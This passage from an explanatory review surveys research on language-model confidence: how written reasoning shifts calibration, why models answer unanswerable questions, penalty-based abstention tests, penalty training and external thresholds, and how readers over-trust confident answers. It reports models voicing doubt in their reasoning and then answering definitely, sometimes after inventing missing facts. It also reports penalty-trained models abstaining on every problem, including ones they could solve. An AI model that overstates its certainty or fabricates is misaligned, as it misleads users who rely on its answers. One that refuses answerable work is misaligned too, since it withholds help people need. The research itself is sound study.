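Removing the alternatives and backtracking worsened calibration the most, as we would expect if the model was weighing evidence. But this left only the steps that supported the answer, and with those steps the model was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning. So a one-sided argument does seem to increase the model's confidence in the answer. The passage in which the model assessed its own confidence had little effect on calibration.

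Chat models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of this kind of exploratory reasoning. For GLM-4, calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.15 to 0.03. Adding "Wait" to the end of the reasoning models' text to make them continue did not reliably help, so the content of the text seems to matter more than its length. Even the reasoning models rarely reported a confidence below 55%.

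Grünefeld and colleagues looked for similar signs in the token probabilities. Five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems and logic puzzles. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty at each token, then summarised each run by its average uncertainty at the beginning, middle and end and by the overall trend. A simple classifier trained on these summaries predicted whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.81, depending on the model. For the best model, the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, uncertainty was usually higher throughout and fell less steeply.

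In one problem, the model had to work out how much more likely one die result was than another. It correctly calculated probabilities of 50% and 25%, then had to decide whether to give the difference or the ratio. In the run where it chose the ratio and answered 200% instead of the expected 25%, its uncertainty at the sentence where it made that choice rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding text.

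This is good evidence that uncertainty rises when the steps go wrong, but the classifier was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, and the models may not use the same signs when they report their confidence. Uncertainty also fell during most wrong runs, though more slowly than during right ones. By another measure, which estimates how well the training data supports a prediction, the models were *less* uncertain about their wrong final answers than about their right ones. Similarly, models in Yax and colleagues' experiment held false beliefs as consistently as true ones.

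### Where the uncertainty goes

Researchers who measure confidence by token probabilities tend to find that reasoning makes it worse. The reason is partly mathematical. If r is the reasoning text, the probability that a model ends up giving the answer a to the question x is

p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

summed over all the texts it could write. Suppose 60% of a model's runs conclude that the answer is 12 and 40% conclude that it is 15, and that by the end of either text the model gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99. Its token confidence is then 99% whichever answer it gives. The uncertainty hasn't gone away, but it now lies in which text the model happens to write. Anyone who samples several runs and counts the answers can recover the 60%.

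In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found this pattern in models that answer questions about images. They scored each measure of confidence by how well it would help someone discard wrong answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than discarding at random. The table compares two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on mathematics problems with pictures.

| Measure | Chat version | Reasoning version |
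|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% | 80% |
| Score for token confidence | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Score for the model's judgment of whether its answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Score for agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.35 | 0.77 |

Reasoning would appear to destroy the model's ability to judge its own reliability if we measured only token confidence, but to more than double it if we measured only agreement. Agreement is not always the better measure, though. When the models had to name pet breeds, a task where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, the score for agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.22.

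Welch and colleagues then tested whether the model's confidence came from having already written the answer. They took 3,900 runs in which the final answer also appeared in the reasoning text, hid every mention of it there and recalculated the model's token confidence in the same answer. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 that the model achieved without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is the most direct evidence that written reasoning makes a model more confident in its answer, at least as measured by its final tokens. The length of the reasoning was not the cause, because confidence was lower after longer texts.

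Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, tried to identify which words in a model's reasoning affect its confidence. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions from five datasets, measured token confidence after the words "So, the answer is", and used regression to find which phrases in the reasoning went with high or low confidence. After removing common words, they found that phrases such as "options hmm" and "answer wait let" went with higher confidence and "let check" with lower, though a human reader would probably not take "hmm" as a sign of certainty.

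One experiment tested whether the phrases caused the confidence by telling the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. Calibration error fell in six of the seven models. If the phrases caused overconfidence, telling the models to use them should have raised the error, but it fell in five of the seven. The instructions also changed the answers. Avoiding the phrases raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 27% to 50%, and using them lowered Phi-4 mini's from 66% to 25%. The experiment shows that instructions about wording can change a model's confidence, but the phrases may just be common in the kinds of question on which models are overconfident.

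### More reasoning or less

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence in four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. The models were generally overconfident, often reporting more than 85% confidence even when wrong. The researchers could also vary the amount of reasoning in o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results were more mixed than the abstract's claim that models become "even more overconfident with deeper reasoning".

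On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and reduced calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose by much more. Calibration improved on average across all five sets of questions. The results probably differ because further steps can correct a calculation but can't recover a date the model never learned, so on SimpleQA the extra argument adds little evidence.

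Yoon and colleagues found improvements on trivia, unlike Mei and colleagues on SimpleQA, but the two studies made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with chat models, whereas Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less in models that already reasoned. When Yoon and colleagues made their models reason for longer, they also found no reliable gain. SimpleQA is also much harder than TriviaQA. All four of Mei and colleagues' models got less than 40% right on SimpleQA, while most of Yoon and colleagues' models got over 70% on TriviaQA.

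Mei and colleagues also looked only at questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these is zero, so calibration error equals average confidence. From low to high reasoning, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This rise doesn't by itself show that reasoning made calibration worse, because a perfectly calibrated model could produce the same result. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions with 50% confidence and gets 50 right. It then reasons for longer, corrects 40 of its mistakes and reports 90% confidence on every question. It is perfectly calibrated both times, yet its confidence on the ten questions it still gets wrong has risen from 50% to 90%. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of harm, because accuracy hardly improved on that test.

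In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose a mechanism for this kind of harm. They suggest that the first few sentences of reasoning commit the model to a hypothesis, later sentences build on it, and confidence grows while the chance of being right stays the same. They tested the idea mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with 47 trick questions and four prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning. Only 42% of the responses in the whole study were usable.

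The study's own figures mostly contradict its claim that calibration gets worse with more reasoning. From no reasoning to the most, accuracy rose from 46% to 74% and average confidence from 95% to 98%, so the gap between them shrank from 49 percentage points to 25. The claim relies on the reported calibration errors, which rose from 0.04 without reasoning to 0.10 with brief reasoning, then fell to 0.015 with the most. These errors can't be right, because calibration error can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which was still 0.25 when the reported error was 0.015. The proposed mechanism is plausible and fits the effect of one-sided arguments in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, but this study adds almost no support for it.

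The results in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) favour long reasoning over short, although this title also suggests that reasoning is harmful. The researchers gave models problems with several correct answers, such as finding every timetable without conflicts or every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target. For example, three subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} add up to 5, namely {5}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. A model that lists only two of them has found 67% of the solutions. The researchers compared this share with the model's stated confidence.

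The study compared a short-reasoning and a long-reasoning model in each of three pairs: Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and on; DeepSeek-V3 and R1; and GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. On the timetables, the short-reasoning models all had calibration errors above 0.78. Long reasoning reduced the error in every pair, to below 0.10 for o4-mini, but it stayed above 0.56 for the two open models. Confidence tended to be lower when texts were longer. As the problems got harder, the long-reasoning models became less confident, while the short-reasoning models stayed confident even as they missed more solutions.

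The measure is slightly unfair because confidence in a list can mean either the probability that the list is complete or the share of solutions it contains. A model that has found nine of ten solutions should give a probability of zero that its list is complete, but the test scores 90% as ideal. High confidence from the weaker models was wrong in both senses. Even with long reasoning, Qwen3-8B found only about 10% of the timetables.

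When a model searches for several solutions, each new one shows that its earlier list was incomplete, and so that any confidence it had in that list was misplaced. Trying to remember a date doesn't produce this kind of evidence, which may be why more reasoning lowered confidence on timetables but made overconfidence worse on SimpleQA.

Confidence can also become more accurate when a model reviews the reasoning for flaws. Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning text to a model in a new session and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In one case, a model had answered with 75% confidence that Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra in 1961, but the correct year is 1969. When prompted to look for flaws, the reviewing model found that the reasoning relied on guesses about the artists' lives and lowered the confidence to 20%. Reviews that looked for flaws reduced the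 average calibration error on difficult questions, while a neutral request for confidence slightly increased it. Claude, however, became more overconfident when it reviewed its reasoning. Some of the benefit may come from lowering confidence in every answer, which improves an overconfident model's calibration even if the review doesn't distinguish good reasoning from bad.

### Doubts that do not reach the answer

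Some questions have no good answer, and the right response is to say so. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. In one, a dog's owner states the dose of a medicine per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. Others are mathematics problems from which the researchers removed essential information.

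To isolate the effect of training a model to reason, one study compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less well even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers to answerable questions more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Changing the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects.

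The reasoning texts contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers did. The models often raised a doubt and then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. In these cases the models seem to have assessed the uncertainty at least partly correctly, but their final answers did not reflect it.

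Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards are the cause. They tested Tülu 3, a series of open models released at successive stages of post-training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during the earlier stages, then got worse after the stage that rewards answers a program can verify. This fits the view that developers train models to guess. A prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, so the models could recognise the problem in at least some of the questions they should not have answered.

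This also helps to reconcile AbstentionBench with Yoon and colleagues' results. Both tested models trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. These models were better at reporting their confidence in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, but worse at declining to answer in AbstentionBench. Yoon and colleagues asked for a level of confidence, so the models were prompted to express any doubt. AbstentionBench asked only the question, so the models had to express doubt unprompted. Yoon and colleagues' questions also all had answers, unlike some in AbstentionBench.

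The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both far behind current ones. A small language model, which agreed with human judges 88% of the time, was used to classify responses as abstaining or not. OpenAI's tests with missing images showed that this behaviour can change a lot between versions of a model.

### Reasoning beyond the training data

The written steps may only imitate solutions from the training data. If so, they would work on familiar problems and fail on unfamiliar ones, even if they looked equally orderly on both. This is hard to test with commercial chatbots, because outsiders don't know exactly what was in their training data.

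In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), researchers at Arizona State University avoided this problem by training small language models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, where they controlled all the training data. They then tested the models on problems that differed from that data in either the task, the length of the reasoning or the format of the question. The models' written reasoning broke down as the problems became less like the training data, and the researchers called it a "brittle mirage".

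If large models reason in the same way, their confidence should be least reliable on unfamiliar problems. When a model has written a series of orderly steps, little in its own text would suggest that they don't apply. This is an inference, because the experiment tested whether reasoning gives the right result and didn't measure the models' confidence.

Results from small models may not apply to large ones. A network trained on a few artificial tasks can draw only on those tasks when given a new one, while a large model has been trained on many kinds of problem and may have learned methods that transfer between them. But a large model's training data covers so much that it is hard to find a problem outside it. Even in ProteinWorld, models could succeed by applying a familiar method to new numbers, because Bayes' theorem is standard in statistics textbooks.

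The new mathematics that models produced in 2026 is a stronger reply, but it doesn't show that their confidence was as reliable as their results, because nobody had to rely on how sure the models were.

Some evidence suggests that confidence also becomes more accurate in larger models. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models' advantage in calibration grew with model size. In Grünefeld and colleagues' experiment, the logic puzzles were less likely than the mathematics problems to have been in the training data. On these puzzles, the uncertainty in the reasoning text predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 for the largest model (8 billion parameters), but only 0.52 and 0.55 for two of the smaller ones.

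## Whether models become more careful when errors cost more

In AbstentionBench, models often raised a doubt in their reasoning and then answered anyway. But the prompts did not state the consequences of a wrong answer, and a person who guesses in a pub quiz may refuse to guess about a dose of medicine. To test whether models adjust in the same way, researchers put a scoring rule in the prompt, vary only the penalty for errors, and count how often the models abstain.

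### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns 0. Answering is then worthwhile only when the probability p of being right is above the answer threshold, L/(1 + L). The table applies this rule to an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Penalty L | Answer threshold | Expected score of answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | +0.67 |
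| 1 | 50% | +0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |
| 100 | 99% | −29.3 |

So the same answer, with the same evidence, is worth giving when the penalty for an error is 1 but not when it is 9.

A model's average score on a test is (1 + L) × the share of questions it answers × (its accuracy on those questions − the threshold). A model that always abstains scores zero. A score below zero means that the model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was below the threshold.

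This can happen for several reasons. The model may have no information about which of its answers are wrong. It may have that information but not use it when deciding whether to answer. Or it may fail to follow the instruction, either because it never treats abstaining as an option or because it doesn't compare its confidence with the threshold. The abstention rate alone can't distinguish these failures. For example, a model that assigned 99.9% confidence to every answer would be following the rule if it answered everything at a penalty of 100, even if that confidence was unjustified.

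### Penalties up to 100

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* describes a test called RiskEval, which records a model's stated confidence and whether it answers or abstains. The researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a graduate-level science test called GPQA Diamond, and school mathematics problems. The prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, but the model had to work out how confident it should be before answering.

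The models' abstention rate changed little when the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100, or when they were instructed to abstain if their confidence was too low. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found a similar result when they tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on mathematics, medicine and science. Even at a penalty of 100, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. A model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong would average −9.1 per question at that penalty.

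The RiskEval researchers then applied the threshold themselves, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough. This raised every model's score. The table shows four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by 1 + L so that the largest penalties don't dominate the average.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the rule | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied |
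|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The researchers conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. The improvement is weak evidence for this, because all ten improved scores are still below zero. A model that reported 50% confidence in every answer would give no indication of which answers were right. But at a penalty of 10, the rule would withhold all of them, and the model's score would rise to zero, above all ten models' scores.

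GPT-4.1-mini is close to such a case. It was right only about 7% of the time, and discarding its least confident answers did not make the rest more accurate. Applying the threshold still improved its score by 0.68, almost twice the improvement for Gemini 3 Flash, whose confidence was far more informative. When most answers on a test are wrong, withholding answers for almost any reason will raise the score.

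The science questions provide better evidence. Judging from the published figures, GPT-5-nano got at most about 77% of them right. The researchers then discarded progressively more of its least confident answers. Accuracy on the remaining answers, averaged over these stages, was 83%, so the model's confidence helped identify errors.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models failed in different ways. GPT-5-nano answered with a reported confidence of about 50%, although the rule required at least 91%. Its decisions missed the threshold by an average of 37 percentage points. For Qwen3-Next the average was only 2.5 points, because its confidence was nearly always high enough to justify answering. Its main problem was that this confidence was unwarranted, so basing its decisions more closely on that confidence would not have helped much.

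The prompt's wording may also have discouraged models from abstaining. The prompt listed the score for each outcome, then included the sentence "Provide your best answer in your own words", which a model could reasonably take as a request to answer. The version with the extra instruction kept that sentence.

### Four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions, using a prompt that stated the threshold. The prompt also offered partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as a penalty for errors.

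With one exception, each increase in the threshold led each model to abstain more. Stating a penalty of 1 also raised all four models' scores at that penalty. Grok 4's rose the most, from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still answered too often and scored below zero.

Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. But they did not ask the models how confident they were, so the models may have doubted some answers and given them anyway. Another part of the experiment helps separate these explanations. They had each model answer a question twice, then asked it whether the two answers agreed. If it said they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

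The table shows the results when the prompt included no scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1. The last two columns show what the same answers would have scored at a penalty of 3.

| Model | Right and wrong, one answer | Right and wrong, with the check | Score at penalty 3, one answer | Score at penalty 3, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
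| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28% | 61%, 9% | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44% | 42%, 14% | −0.83 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47% | 36%, 15% | −0.92 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30% | 34%, 20% | −0.53 | −0.26 |

Gemini 3 Pro's two answers contained enough information to beat always abstaining by a wide margin, but the model failed to do so when the prompt stated the threshold. It didn't use the available information, though that information may not have been easy to use, because a single answer doesn't directly show what a second attempt would produce. For Claude Opus 4.5, the check removed only a third of the errors, and most of those that remained were mistakes the model made consistently.

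### One line that offers abstention

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave the same instruction to much smaller models. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three stages of their post-training. Moon asked them 500 trivia questions, with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often they abstained on average.

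| Prompt | No scoring rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. The 92% abstention rate at the highest threshold is therefore not enough to show that the models were suitably cautious, since they abstained about as often at 50%, and on more than half of the questions with no scoring rule at all.

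Abstention also failed to rise without the line, when it had plenty of room, so the limited room above 93% doesn't fully explain the result. With the line, four other open models abstained only 38% to 66% of the time, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points.

Other changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, a request for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%. Permission to say "I don't know", with no mention of a threshold, produced 55% abstention.

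Without the extra line, the models also sometimes declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one. No fixed probability could justify both decisions, because an answer with less than a 50% chance of being right also has less than a 90% chance. These reversals affected 13.5% of questions on average and about 40% for the worst model. Some may be noise, or the stated threshold may have changed the model's estimate.

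Decisions were much more consistent with the extra line. The finished version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of the 500 questions at every threshold, as a model would if it thought each answer was more likely to be wrong than right. When it had to answer those questions, it got 32% right. But the models had information that could have identified many of the correct answers. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and applied a 50% threshold. On average, models using this approach answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right.

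To test whether the models could follow the rule, Moon gave them the probability. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%". The model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. In this example, it should give the answer if the threshold was 50% and withhold it if the threshold was 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average score was 0.037.

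When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18. For the versions of Tulu 3, it was between 0.30 and 0.51, compared with 0.05 or less when an answer was present. So these models could partly apply the rule as arithmetic but not to their own answers. Two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better when given a probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 with the answer present. But raising the threshold changed how often they abstained on real questions by only about three points.

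### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the difference most likely comes from the size and quality of the models. Kalai and colleagues tested the leading models of early 2026, while Moon tested far weaker ones with the same instruction and similar questions. On a cleaned-up selection from SimpleQA, Moon's four finished models did not abstain detectably more at 90% than at 75%.

RiskEval's models fall between these groups, but RiskEval also used a different prompt. GPT-5-mini hardly reacted to a thousandfold increase in the penalty in RiskEval, but it almost stopped abstaining when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess on SimpleQA. It seems to respond much more to explicit instructions than to a penalty from which it has to work out what to do. However, the two experiments used different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

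*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice questions and varied both the penalty for a wrong answer and the wording of the instruction about abstaining. Moon reports that the wording mattered more than the penalty. But the penalties were mild. A right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost between 0.5 and 2, so the confidence needed to justify answering ranged only from 11% to 33%. When Kumaran and colleagues stated a confidence threshold directly, GPT-4o responded to it but was too cautious at low thresholds. Moon also describes an earlier test in which frontier models were better at deciding whether to answer when they did so separately from answering the question.

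The experiments also seem to disagree because they measure different things. Moon's small models with the extra line were extremely careful as measured by abstention rate, but the frontier models were better at matching their abstention to the threshold. Both groups scored poorly at the highest threshold, where the frontier models gave too many wrong answers and the small models answered so rarely that they scored almost the same as a model that always abstains.

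None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. On Artificial Analysis's factual benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 got about 79 of every 100 questions right and 12 wrong. If it gave the same answers at a penalty of 3, it would score roughly +43 per 100 questions, compared with 0 for always abstaining. At a penalty of 9, it would score roughly −29. To do better, it would have to withhold more of its doubtful answers, and a benchmark with one fixed penalty can't show whether it would.

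### Training with a penalty

If stating a penalty in the prompt isn't enough, developers can use the penalty in training. Mohamadi and colleagues' version, Reinforced Hesitation, replaces the right-or-wrong reward in reinforcement learning with the same scoring rule, which penalizes errors.

The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%. These models abstained selectively, on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones.

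They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. The last two columns of the table show how each trained version would score at a low and a high penalty.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | 0.81 | +0.25 |
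| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.60 | +0.35 |

Training with a penalty of 10 removed about 9 wrong answers per 100 questions but also 26 right ones. At that penalty, a model should answer only if it has at least a 91% chance of being right. If the two versions were otherwise equally able, about 75% of the withheld answers would have been right, so withholding them was the correct decision, though it would have been the wrong one at a penalty of 1. The same method also reduced errors in medicine, including on an exam that was not part of the training.

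This is good evidence that small models can learn to identify answers that aren't worth the risk. But each version learned to suit one penalty, so someone still has to choose the right version for each task. To get a single model that adjusts, Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty during training and stated it in the prompt. Abstention rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points between the separately trained versions.

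Too high a penalty can also stop a model from answering at all. With a penalty of 20, the puzzle model learned to abstain on everything. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this with a model whose answers to a set of problems were initially 70.1% correct. At that accuracy, answering every problem gives an average score of zero when the penalty is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. After training with a penalty a quarter of this break-even value, the model abstained on at most 3% of new problems. With a penalty four times the break-even value, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

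It would have been better to keep answering those problems. The model seems to have learned whether answering was worthwhile on average, instead of which problems to answer. In a run with a penalty slightly above the break-even point, it still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy improved quickly enough during training to make answering worthwhile. In the runs with the largest penalty, answering would have been worthwhile only at 90% accuracy, and the model stopped answering before it reached that level.

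*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains why a model that has almost stopped answering may get stuck there. If a model answers with probability q, the training signal that would change q is proportional to q(1 − q). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. A model that rarely answers therefore learns very slowly whether it should. It can recover in principle, but that may take an extremely long time.

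One remedy is to penalise needless abstention as well. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses L points and abstaining loses A, then answering is worthwhile when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than (L − A)/(1 + L). With a penalty of 9 for errors and 1 for abstaining, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions and found that accuracy on the answerable ones dropped sharply when there was no penalty for declining them. Adding the penalty restored much of that accuracy, and the models still declined most of the unanswerable questions. Outside a test, refusing to answer often does harm too, for example by delaying a patient's treatment.

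Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 7B to follow the threshold directly. In the training examples, the model answered if its estimated chance of being right met a stated threshold of 50% or 90%, and abstained otherwise. After training, it answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, when it should have answered more at the lower threshold. The 30% threshold had not appeared in training. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

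However, the new caution depended on the wording of the prompt. At a 75% threshold, the first version answered 1% of the questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. The version trained on four thresholds had the same weakness. A request for brevity doesn't affect whether an answer is right, so the models had not learned to weigh confidence against the penalty for errors in general. The result may be partly specific to OLMo. Moon ran the same training once on Qwen2.5-7B, and the trained model scored better than always abstaining would have at the unfamiliar 75% threshold.

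### Applying the threshold outside the model

Developers can leave the decision to ordinary software instead of teaching the model to weigh how serious an error would be. The software shows an answer only if its estimated probability of being right is above the threshold. Raising the threshold then never makes the system show more answers, and the rule still applies when someone asks for a short reply. But the method needs a good estimate of the probability.

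Moon's version used labelled examples to convert the models' judgments of their own answers into probabilities. For all 12 small models, it scored clearly higher at a 50% threshold than the prompt that offered abstention. At 75% there was no clear difference, and at 90% there was little to gain because few of the models' answers were reliable enough.

Those labelled examples came from the test questions. When Moon took the examples from TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects, the system answered 29% of the questions at a 75% threshold and scored below zero. With examples from PopQA and questions from TriviaQA, it was too cautious, though it still did well at a 50% threshold. The same reply can mean an 80% chance of being right on one set of questions and a much lower chance on another.

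Predicting more accurately which answers are right doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times each, then trained a separate copy of the model to predict which answers were right. They compared the copy's predictions with the original model's judgments, after adjusting both to match observed accuracy on another set of TriviaQA questions.

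On new TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the system answered 30.9% of questions with the trained judge instead of 20.2%, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. So a trained copy of the model could extract information from the same question and answer that the original model missed when judging. In the same study, 12 attempts to improve the answering model with reinforcement learning gave no consistent benefit.

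The trained judge was less reliable on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, than on TriviaQA. At the 85% threshold, at most 15% of the answers should be wrong, but 34% were wrong on NQ-Open, compared with 11% on TriviaQA. The judge still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its probabilities were too high. Averaged over both thresholds, the system scored slightly worse than one that always abstained.

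Faulty grading accounts for some of this. Terven and colleagues reviewed 75 responses from NQ-Open and found that the automatic grader had marked 19 correct ones as errors. After they corrected those grades, the score was close to zero, and the system was not clearly better or worse than always abstaining, even though the new questions were also short, factual and in English. Developers need examples with known answers to correct the probabilities for a new kind of question, and they are least likely to have them for the unusual questions where caution matters most.

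## What happens when people rely on confident answers

Most chatbot users have no software that withholds doubtful answers, so they have to decide for themselves which answers to trust. Often they have only the text to judge by, and they tend to read it the way they would read a person's writing.

Judging people's knowledge by how fluently and confidently they speak works fairly well. Someone who can talk about a subject fluently and in detail has usually spent time learning about it, because the vocabulary and details are hard to pick up otherwise. Confidence is informative too, because people who are often confidently wrong lose their colleagues' trust, which gives them a reason to hedge when they are unsure. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* describes research on "human generalization", inferring what someone knows from the little we have seen of them. For example,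 if a friend is fussy about other people's grammar, we might expect them to construct sentences well. The researchers argue that people form beliefs about language models in the same way.

Inferring that an answer is right because it sounds sure works much less well when fluent, assured text takes no effort to produce. Suppose a colleague gets 60% of some kind of question right, and sounds sure in 90% of her right answers but only 20% of her wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, when she sounds sure, she is right 87% of the time. Now suppose a chatbot also gets 60% right, but sounds sure in 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. When it sounds sure, it is right only 61% of the time. Someone who trusts the chatbot's confident answers as much as the colleague's will overestimate their accuracy by 26 percentage points, although both get the same share of questions right overall.

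### How well readers judge the answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much readers misjudge the accuracy of real models' answers. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States, few of whom had expertise in the subjects. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are far behind current ones, but the experiment mainly tests readers' judgment.

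In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues compared the participants' estimates with the models' own confidence, which they took from token probabilities and did not show to the participants.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
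| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models had information that would have helped readers do this. Readers who thought they knew a subject well were not detectably better at telling the answers apart than the others.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, but the choice of questions may have exaggerated this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high, so readers saw many more doubtful answers than they normally would. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been too trusting for that reason alone. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so bad at picking out the wrong answers.

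In the second experiment, another 179 participants read responses that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Some responses gave a long explanation, some a short one and some only the answer. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one 34.

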